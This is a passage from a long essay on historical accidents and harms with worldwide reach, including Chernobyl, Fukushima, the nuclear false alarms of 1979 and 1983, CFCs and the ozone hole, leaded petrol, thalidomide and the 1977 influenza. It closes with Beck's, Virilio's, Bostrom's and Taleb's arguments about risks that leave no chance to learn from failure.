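Bravo shows that a good laboratory can misjudge a reaction in the very material it is working with. It does not show that the ignition calculation was unreliable. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, so missing one reaction was enough to make their prediction wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for an upper limit, and a missing reaction would have had to overcome a large margin to change their conclusion. However, an error in the atmosphere calculation could have led to a global catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

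### Chernobyl

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine happened during a safety test. If the plant lost its outside electricity, its diesel generators would take time to start. Engineers wanted to find out whether a turbine could, as it slowed down, power some of the reactor's cooling pumps until then.

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with several dangerous features. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and helps sustain the chain reaction, so power falls if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite sustained the reaction and the water mainly absorbed neutrons. When water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, which made more steam. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

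Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. In an RBMK, each of the main rods had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing section, and there was water below the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out that water and briefly increased the power at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The space around the reactor could withstand the steam from only about two broken fuel channels, out of more than 1,600.

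On 25 April 1986 operators began to reduce power for the test, but the electricity grid still needed the plant, so the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. Just after midnight the power dropped almost to zero, for reasons that remain unclear. By then xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, was slowing the reaction. The operators raised nearly all the control rods to compensate. They reached only 200 megawatts of heat, instead of the 700 planned for the test, but decided to go ahead.

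At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed down, the water flow fell and more steam formed in the core. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began. Alarms for a rapid rise in power followed three seconds later, and within moments explosions destroyed the reactor. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes two explanations for the surge. Steam from the weakening flow may have started it, or the descending control rods may have.

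Soviet experts at first blamed the operators, and an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted their account. The group changed its mind in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after learning how the control rods worked. It concluded that the rods had probably been decisive, though nobody might ever know for certain. Soviet experts had accused the operators of breaking a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule had existed. The operators did break a rule that required a minimum number of rods in the core, but the computer that calculated the figure needed 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. They also thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with too few rods inserted the shutdown system could make things worse. The group still criticised them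 severely for changing the test on the spot.

Every RBMK shared the rod fault, and staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had noticed the rise in power in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. A partial accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975 could have been a warning shot, a limited accident that shows a larger one is possible, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused it. The Soviet nuclear industry largely ignored both warnings, unlike the boiler engineers, who had learned from earlier failures.

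### How far the fallout went, and how many it will kill

The fire burned for about ten days and sent radioactive iodine and caesium high into the air. On 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Shifting winds carried the material over most of Europe. Rain left heavy patches of fallout in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, and lighter ones as far away as Scandinavia, Austria and Wales. Some restrictions on sheep in Wales lasted until 2012. Laboratories in Japan and North America detected traces of the material.

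The harm from the fallout fell off much faster than the ability to detect it. The table gives rounded average doses from the United Nations committee on radiation, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the risk to health. Natural sources give an average person about 2.4 mSv a year. The last column gives estimated cancer deaths, calculated by multiplying each dose by the number of people and by a commonly used risk of one cancer death per 20 sieverts.

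| Group | People | Average extra dose by 2005 | Calculated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean-up workers** | 530,000 | 120 mSv | 3,200 |
| **Evacuees** | 115,000 | 30 mSv | 170 |
| **Residents of contaminated areas in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine** | 6.4 million | 9 mSv | 2,900 |
| **Other European countries** | 500 million | 0.3 mSv | 7,500 |

The average person in western Europe received 1/400 of a clean-up worker's average dose, about the same as six weeks of natural radiation. But western Europe had so many people that they account for more than half of the calculated deaths.

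This is the main reason published estimates differ so much. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A year later the World Health Organization projected up to 9,000, because it also included several million people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated about 16,000 for the whole of Europe, and the radiation scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. Greenpeace put deaths from cancer at about 93,000.

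These projections all assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Regulators find this a sensible basis for protecting people, but no one can confirm it at 0.3 mSv. Around 100 million of those 500 million Europeans will die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect an extra 7,500 deaths. For that reason, the UN committee declines to project deaths at such low doses. Doctors can attribute far fewer deaths to the accident with confidence. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, mostly from drinking contaminated milk, though nearly all survived.

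Physically, then, Chernobyl was a continental accident, with traces elsewhere. Its effects on energy policy spread further.

### Fukushima and the reaction abroad

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea wall and flooded most of the generators and electrical switchboards, many of which were in basements. The plant had 13 generators, but the same flood disabled 12 of them. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

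The plant released much less radioactive material than Chernobyl, and the wind carried most of it over the Pacific. About 160,000 people left their homes. Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation and linked more than 2,300 deaths in the region to evacuation and displacement. Many of the latter were among elderly people who had been moved out of hospitals and care homes.

Radiation from the Fukushima accident did no measurable harm outside Japan, but governments thousands of kilometres away closed reactors. Germany shut its oldest ones within days, and parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023. Italians had voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its remaining plants by 1990. The government was planning to build new ones when the Fukushima accident happened, and in June 2011 about 94% of voters rejected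 the idea. Japan ran no reactors for nearly two years from September 2013.

Such reactions can also cause harm. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that Germany's nuclear closures had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. Their estimate depends on what Germany would otherwise have done, which is uncertain because an earlier government had already planned a slower phase-out. If the estimate is roughly right, the reaction in one distant country killed far more people than Fukushima's radiation.

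Some of the changes elsewhere dealt with faults that other plants shared. After 1986 Soviet engineers altered the rods and fuel in the remaining RBMKs, and after 2011 European regulators checked whether a flood could disable all of a plant's backup power. The case for closing German reactors was different, since none of them faced a Pacific tsunami. Chancellor Angela Merkel, who trained as a physicist, argued that the accident had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a technically advanced country. That is a reasonable argument for trusting safety estimates less in general, though it is weak evidence about any particular reactor. Chernobyl also led governments to adopt a treaty in 1986 that requires them to notify each other quickly of accidents whose fallout might cross a border.

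### The statistics of nuclear accidents

Major nuclear accidents have been so few that their frequency is hard to estimate. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each. Accidents that cost at least $20 million (at 2013 prices) have become rarer per reactor since the 1970s. Soon after Three Mile Island, the typical accident became cheaper, but the most expensive ones became much costlier. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage in their data.

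This is an extreme example of a heavy tail. One way to describe such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest cost included, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is below 1, the largest event typically makes up a fraction of roughly 1 − α of the total. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) uses this relation to turn Fukushima's 60% into an α of 0.4. At that value, an accident ten times as expensive is still 40% as likely. If α were 2, it would be 1% as likely. Below 1, the distribution has no finite average at all. Real losses have some upper limit, but the average of past accidents would still be a very poor guide to the future.

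The same analysis suggests that the very largest accidents are too large even for this distribution. Sornette calls such events "dragon kings" and thinks they have a different mechanism from smaller accidents, in which a release passes some threshold and runs out of control. The evidence comes from only a few accidents, and the statistical tests lose power when they cover only the 20 largest.

The exact numbers are open to doubt, for good reasons. The cost of an accident depends partly on what a society chooses to clean up and whom it compensates, so Fukushima may look worse than Chernobyl partly because Japan was richer and kept better accounts. No complete official list of accidents exists, and small ones in the Soviet Union are especially likely to be missing. The data also mix old designs with new ones, and the estimate of 0.4 would change a great deal without Fukushima. However, radiation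 releases, which do not depend on prices, also include extreme outliers.

Wheatley and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within fifty years. No accident as costly as Three Mile Island occurred in the first ten years, but this is little evidence against their estimate, which gave that outcome a 50% chance.

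### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

A nuclear war that started by mistake could kill far more people than any reactor accident. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but the blasts and fallout alone would kill an enormous number of people.

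Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles (National Security Archive). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched what officers expected of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Alarms were also sounding at several defence sites (UPI, 2019), so it did not look like a broken screen.

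The attack looked realistic because the data came from a test that simulated one. The test data had got into the live warning system, which automatically sent them to the command centres. Since all the centres were seeing the same false data, their agreement was very little evidence that the attack was real.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data failed to confirm an attack. Radars had also detected no missiles, and officers concluded that the alarm was false.

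Accounts differ on how far the warning travelled up the chain of command. The National Security Archive's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) repeats the story that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report some 250 missiles. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another alarm and the reported number was 2,200. Either way, Brzezinski learned that the warning was false just before he would have called the president. Soviet leaders heard about the 1979 alarm and complained to Washington. They had reason to, because Soviet commanders might have mistaken the American alert for preparations to attack.

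On 26 September 1983 the Soviet system made a similar mistake. Shortly after midnight, in a bunker south of Moscow, the computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He admitted that he had not been sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

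The error came three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise American attack. The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated. He had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, as he did. But a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and radar could have detected it only in the last part of its flight. If Petrov had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders would have had less time to wait for radar and more reason to decide without it.

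On both nights, people checked the warning against a source of evidence that did not share its fault. This safeguard works only if there is enough time and the second source shows no sign of an attack. If a real rocket launch or a radar fault had coincided with either alarm, the officers would have had two apparently independent signs of an attack and only minutes to decide whether to believe them.

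## Chemicals and a virus that spread worldwide, 1921 to 1987

Two of the most widespread chemical harms of the twentieth century came from products that worked as intended. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped invent both products. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1928 his team developed a new kind of refrigerant. The harms were accidents in the broad sense that nobody intended them, but there was no explosion or stuck valve to investigate.

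### Why a safe refrigerant damaged the ozone layer

Early domestic refrigerators contained poisonous fluids such as ammonia or sulphur dioxide. A speaker at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recounted that leaks caused severe accidents in homes where families slept close to the machine. Midgley's team replaced these fluids with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and hardly react with anything. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

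By 1938 CFCs sold as Freon had 15% of the refrigerant market, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, and by 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year. A leaking ammonia refrigerator could kill a family without harming anyone in the next street. A Freon leak did not harm the family, but the effects of CFCs reached much further than those of ammonia.

CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are chemically unreactive, which also kept them in the air. Most gases are removed from the lower atmosphere when rain washes them out, sunlight breaks them up, or reactive molecules attack them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, don't absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground, and don't react with those molecules. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalled that the British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFC-11, one of the two main types, and found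 roughly as much in the air as industry had ever made.

Over several years air currents carry the molecules into the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the world's ozone. At about 25 kilometres and above, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split them, which sets free a chlorine atom. The atom then reacts in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), then passes it to a loose oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule. It destroys an estimated total of about 10,000 to 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks to lower levels and rain removes it. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and the United Nations Environment Programme lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the consequences of losing it.

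### The warning of 1974

In an invitation quoted by Andersen and Sherman, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told other companies in 1972 that the world was releasing nearly a billion pounds of these compounds a year and that nobody knew what became of them. The companies set up a research programme, but Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, found the answer first. In June 1974 they described the chlorine reactions in *Nature* and warned that CFCs would destroy ozone.

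They calculated that a CFC molecule would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If factories release an amount E each year and the average molecule lasts L years, the total in the air levels off when losses equal releases, at

C = E × L

In the early 1970s the atmosphere contained about five years' worth of CFC production. Even if production did not grow, that amount would eventually increase tenfold if the gas lasted 50 years in the atmosphere, and thirtyfold if it lasted 150 years. Molina and Rowland also pointed out that because the gas rises slowly, any ozone loss would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it and stopped the releases.

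The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFC sprays within a few years. Other countries did less, and manufacturers objected that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its forecast of the eventual global loss, from about 16% in its 1979 report to between 2 and 4% in 1984, as chemists corrected their estimates of how fast various reactions occur.

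### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station was falling steeply every southern spring. They could compare their readings with records going back to the 1950s. An American satellite had measured the low values too, but software had marked them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

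Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, describes in *The Ozone Hole* (2004) the loss of more than half the total ozone over Antarctica between September and November, at heights where chemists had thought ozone was safe. He explains that most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally in two compounds that do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, a ring of wind traps the air over the pole, where it cools below about −80 °C. Clouds of ice and nitric acid form, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles to produce chlorine gas. In spring, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy nearly all the ozone at those heights within weeks.

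Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases in their calculations, and had written that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. As with the lithium in Castle Bravo, a reaction left out of the calculations made the result much worse than forecast. CFC factories and most CFC users were in the Northern Hemisphere. The Geophysical Institute's *Ozone Holes and Good Intentions* recounts that some scientists at first doubted that northern industry could have caused a hole over Antarctica.

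Ozone loss was fast because the polar reactions require two ClO molecules to meet, so their rate depends on the square of the ClO concentration. Crutzen notes that when the concentration grew by 4% a year, the loss grew by 8%. The stratosphere eventually held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, which made the reactions about 36 times as fast. A steady rise in emissions therefore had an effect too small to notice for decades, then a very large one within about ten years.

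### The Montreal Protocol and the slow repair

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before researchers announced the aircraft measurements that settled the cause of the hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Governments tightened the treaty as the evidence grew stronger, and production ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing ones by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. Every country has ratified it. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont and others could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

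Even a complete ban works slowly. If a gas has an average lifetime of L years, the fraction still in the air t years after releases stop is e^(−t/L). CFC-12, the other main type, has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so 61% of it remains after 50 years. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), from the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

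Weather makes individual years a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar wind produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, reported that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

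### Two worlds with much less ozone

The damage could have been far greater if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine also destroys ozone, but the compounds that keep chlorine harmless for most of the year hold bromine only weakly, so bromine can destroy ozone without polar clouds. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) concluded that the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

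Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) repeats an estimate that bromine is 45 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone, and attributes the escape to a chance decision by DuPont to use chlorine. Chance is probably too strong a word, because manufacturers had an ordinary reason to prefer chlorine, which cost less. But nobody chose it to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew that either element was a threat. Because bromine cost more, people had several extra decades to learn the chemistry.

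The other calculation keeps CFCs and removes the treaty. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...?*, simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year without limit. The figures compare global ozone with 1980:

| Year | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| **2020** | 17% of the world's ozone gone |
| **2053 to 2058** | Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere collapses almost to zero |
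| **2060** | Sunburning ultraviolet light more than doubles in the northern mid-latitude summer |
| **2065** | 67% of the world's ozone gone |

The tropical collapse resembles the Antarctic hole. As ozone disappears, the air cools, until the tropical stratosphere is cold enough for the same reactions on particles that destroy ozone over Antarctica. The loss stays moderate for decades and then accelerates.

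The simulation is too gloomy as a forecast, because people would hardly have let production grow for another forty years with a sixth of the ozone layer already gone. It is more useful as a measure of how much harm the product could do. A late ban would still have left a great deal of chlorine in the air for the rest of the century.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley's other invention, tetraethyl lead, went on sale in the United States in 1923. It let engines run at higher compression, which gave more power from the same fuel. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a New Jersey refinery, some of them in violent delirium. This local accident caused enough alarm that the companies suspended sales the following year.

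*F for Forever*, an essay that covers Midgley's career, says that scores of scientists warned about the risks from the 1920s on. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended further study. For the next four decades, the industry paid the scientists who did most of the research.

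Henderson turned out to be right, but evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children's intelligence became strong only in the 1970s. The United States began reducing lead in petrol that decade, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, ending 98 years of such use.

Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each, a loss too small to notice in any one person. UNEP often cites a figure of 1.2 million deaths avoided each year by ending the fuel's use. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that lead from all sources had killed 5.5 million adults through heart disease and strokes in 2019, about six times an earlier estimate for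 the same year, mainly because they assumed that lead damages the heart in more ways. Much of today's exposure comes from batteries, paint, cookware and spices. The number of deaths caused by leaded petrol is therefore very uncertain, but even a low estimate far exceeds the number at Bhopal.

The harm reached every continent because refiners everywhere added the same compound. But most of the lead fell near the roads where people burned the fuel, so unlike with the ozone hole, any country could end most of its own exposure by banning the additive.

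### Thalidomide and a separate decision

The sedative thalidomide was also a shared fault, but one regulator kept it off the market in a very large country. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957, and firms eventually sold it in 46 countries. It seemed very safe because even huge doses did not kill laboratory rats. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, although the company had not tested whether it harmed a foetus. If a woman took it between roughly the third and fifth weeks after conception, it could stop her baby's arms and legs from forming. More than 10,000 babies were born with such injuries, about half of them in West Germany, and many died soon after birth.

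In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, found the evidence of safety inadequate and sent the application back. Each time Merrell resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. She asked Merrell for more evidence, including that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

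Merrell's representatives complained about her to her superiors, but she was still refusing to approve the drug in November 1961, when the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the injuries in Germany and Grünenthal withdrew it. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States. Some of their mothers had got the drug abroad, and others had got it from doctors, to whom Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets for supposed trials. The United States had about four times as many births a year as West Germany, so sales on the German scale could have injured thousands.

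Kelsey did not predict the birth defects. Her objection was that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, and that was enough to stop a harm nobody at the agency had thought of. She could also use evidence from countries that had gone first, which would not have existed if every country had approved the drug on the same day. (A similar argument favours diversity among AI models.)

Separate decisions in different countries also slowed the withdrawal. Canadian pharmacies could sell thalidomide until March 1962, and Japanese companies kept selling it until that September, ten months after Lenz's warning. A regulator that demands more evidence delays useful drugs as well as dangerous ones, an objection economists have raised since the United States tightened its rules in 1962. But waiting did very little harm in thalidomide's case, because doctors were using it for sleeplessness and morning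 sickness, which seldom endanger life.

### The influenza virus of 1977

The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 spread without anyone buying it, so no regulator could have kept it out. It appeared in several places in northeast China in May and had gone around the world within about a year. It mainly infected young people because most people born before 1957 had some immunity from earlier, related strains.

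The evidence that someone had stored the virus is that it had mutated so little. An influenza virus has about 13,500 letters of genetic code, and roughly 2 in every 1,000 change each year as it circulates, which makes about 27 changes a year and over 700 from 1950 to 1977. In 1978 Katsuhisa Nakajima, Ulrich Desselberger and Peter Palese compared the new virus with older samples and found far fewer differences from the strains of 1950 than this rate implies. A virus that keeps infecting people or animals keeps changing, so this one had probably spent most of the interval in a freezer. It could conceivably have been preserved in natural ice instead, but nobody has shown influenza returning to humans that way.

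The two main explanations for the virus's release are a laboratory infection and a vaccine trial. A laboratory worker may have caught it, perhaps after a 1976 outbreak of a related swine virus at an American army base led laboratories to take old strains out of storage. Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied this to the World Health Organization. Alternatively, the virus may have spread from a trial of a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. Palese wrote in 2004, citing the Chinese virologist Chi-Ming Chu, that the source was thought to be a trial in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to the virus. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a trial fits the evidence better, since the virus appeared in several places at about the same time and many samples grew poorly at high temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains often do. A trial is the more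 likely explanation, but nobody has published records of one, and neither explanation has been proven.

The number of people infected at the start would have had little effect on the epidemic's eventual size. If cases double every four days, an outbreak that starts with 1,000 people is only ten doublings, or 40 days, ahead of one that starts with a single person. The initial number mainly affects whether the epidemic begins at all. Suppose each case infects 1.5 others on average, with the number varying at random. A chain from one infected person then has about a 42% chance of dying out, but ten separate chains have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of all dying out. A careless laboratory might therefore have several escapes before one causes a pandemic, and self-copying software might likewise escape several times before it spreads widely.

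A commonly repeated estimate of the toll is 700,000 deaths, or about 17 for every 100,000 people then alive. Other estimates are below 5 per 100,000, or fewer than about 210,000 deaths. Another influenza strain was circulating in the same seasons, so it is hard to attribute deaths to one strain or the other. The escaped virus's descendants kept causing seasonal influenza until a new H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009.

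### Growth during the delay

| | First sale or release | Harm became clear | End of main use or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | About 1930 | 1985 | 2010 |
| **Leaded petrol** | 1923 | 1970s | 2021 |
| **Thalidomide as a sedative** | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 to 1962 in most countries |
| **1977 influenza** | 1977 | Within months | 2009 |

The makers of all three products had tested for the danger they expected, which was poisoning of the person who handled or swallowed the product. They had not studied the effects on the stratosphere, on children who breathed street air for years, or on a foetus. More testing of the same kind would have made the products look even safer.

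Delay is more dangerous when use is growing. American production of fluorocarbons grew by 8.7% a year in the 1960s. At that rate, use more than doubles in ten years and rises more than fivefold in twenty. If harm takes twenty years to appear, the first injuries result from less than a fifth of the current level of use, and the harm from later use is still to come. Thalidomide injured babies within months of its use. This short delay is a large part of why it was sold for about four years in most countries, while leaded petrol was sold for decades.

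By the time the harm is clear, people have also come to rely on the product. Nobody could switch off the world's refrigerators in 1987, so manufacturers turned to substitutes, among them hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost untouched. But many HFCs trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs as well.

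## The argument that global accidents rule out trial and error, from 1986

### Beck and the limits of insurance

In the 1980s some social thinkers began to argue that accidents like Chernobyl differed in kind from a burst boiler. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck finished *Risk Society* before the reactor exploded and added a short foreword about it before the book came out in 1986. Beck argued that industrial countries, which had long fought over how to share out wealth, would increasingly fight over how to share out the hazards their industries created. People can't see or smell radiation or traces of pesticide, so they depend on experts to tell them whether they are in danger. Beck's slogan was "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", meaning that such hazards cross borders and that money protects people from them less well than it protects them from hunger.

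In later essays Beck used insurance to test whether a society could still manage its risks. Insurers can cover car crashes because they know roughly how often crashes happen and can pay for the damage. Beck thought neither was true of the worst nuclear, chemical and genetic accidents. No payment could compensate for the loss, and if the victims may include people not yet born, nobody can say when the accident is over and calculate the total damage.

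The history of nuclear power gives his argument some support. In 1957 the United States Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, because private insurers would cover only $60 million. Japanese law required 120 billion yen of cover for the Fukushima plant. Since the accident there, the plant's owner has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over 80 times as much, largely with money the government advanced.

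But insurers may refuse a risk simply because it is too large for one company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism until the American government agreed to share the largest losses. The sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle concluded from this episode that insurers often cover risks they cannot calculate. Other critics reject the slogan about smog, because poor people are more likely to live beside the factory, as they did in Bhopal. A hazard can also cross a border without being severe. Chernobyl's fallout reached most of Europe, but most people there received a very small dose.

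### Virilio's integral accident

The French urbanist Paul Virilio held that whoever invents a technology also invents its accident. Ships made shipwrecks possible, and trains made derailments possible. These accidents happen in one place. From the 1990s Virilio argued that communication at the speed of light had made possible an accident that would happen everywhere at once, which he came to call the integral accident. He thought the stock market crash of October 1987 might be an early symptom. Cubitt, in *Virilio and Total Thought*, describes this idea as the core of Virilio's later writing, in which the accidents of transport, atomic, information and genetic technology become parts of a single catastrophe.

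The claim about invention is almost true by definition, since nobody could die in a train crash before there were trains. It is useful because it implies that the accident record of old technologies cannot include the kinds of accidents that new ones introduce.

Virilio mostly asserts the rest of his argument. A message can reach every country within a second and do no harm unless people or machines act on it. He counted the attacks of 11 September as a worldwide accident partly because people everywhere watched them live, but the planes killed people only in the United States. The 1987 stock market crash is a better example. The economist Richard Roll found that share prices fell by more than 20% that October in 19 of the 23 national markets he studied. Fast connections spread the panic, but people still had time to limit it. The worst of the fall took about a day to pass through the time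 zones, Hong Kong closed its exchange for the rest of the week, central banks lent freely, and the world economy kept growing.

The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked Virilio for using terms from physics without understanding them. Cubitt is more sympathetic but thinks Virilio exaggerated the power of media and computer modelling, because errors and technical glitches constantly interrupt them. Virilio also never explained what would make the harm simultaneous. One possible cause is a fault that many systems share and that a common trigger sets off in all of them.

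### A failure that leaves nobody to learn

Beck and Virilio described a new kind of accident, but they said less about why it should change the way people manage risk. Bostrom gave a reason in 2002. His argument can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have made technology safer mainly by learning from its failures.
2. They can learn from a failure only if enough of them survive it with the means to change what they do.
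3. Some technologies could fail so badly that nobody would be left in that position.
4. People therefore have to foresee and prevent such failures before the first one happens.

Boiler engineers could rely on the first two premises, since they had hundreds of explosions a year to study. Bostrom wrote about what he called existential risks, which would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He pointed out that people learned their habits of dealing with danger from events such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the world wars, all of which humanity survived. He also argued that countries would probably do too little to prevent such risks, because each benefits when the risk falls, whoever pays for it, and so has a motive to let others pay.

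Bostrom counted the Trinity test of 1945 as the first existential risk that people created. The bomb could not in fact have ignited the atmosphere, but he counted the test because the physicists could not be sure of this beforehand. People have to decide on the evidence they have, so it can be worth doing calculations to check for a danger that turns out not to exist.

This argument covers far fewer cases than the phrase "global accidents" suggests. The ozone hole, leaded petrol and the influenza of 1977 all did harm on several continents, and people learned from each of them. Global reach matters because it can leave nobody outside the accident to study it, whereas if an explosion destroys a town, engineers in the next town can study what happened. But an accident must also be extremely severe to leave nobody able to learn from it. In intermediate cases, such as the damage from CFCs, people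 survive and understand the harm but can't quickly reverse it.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, put a similar argument into mathematical form, using the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis where harm is local and people can recover from it. They would forbid any action with a suspected risk of worldwide, irreversible harm unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

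Small risks of ruin add up over time. If the chance of ruin is p every year, the chance of surviving T years is

S = (1 − p)^T

At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

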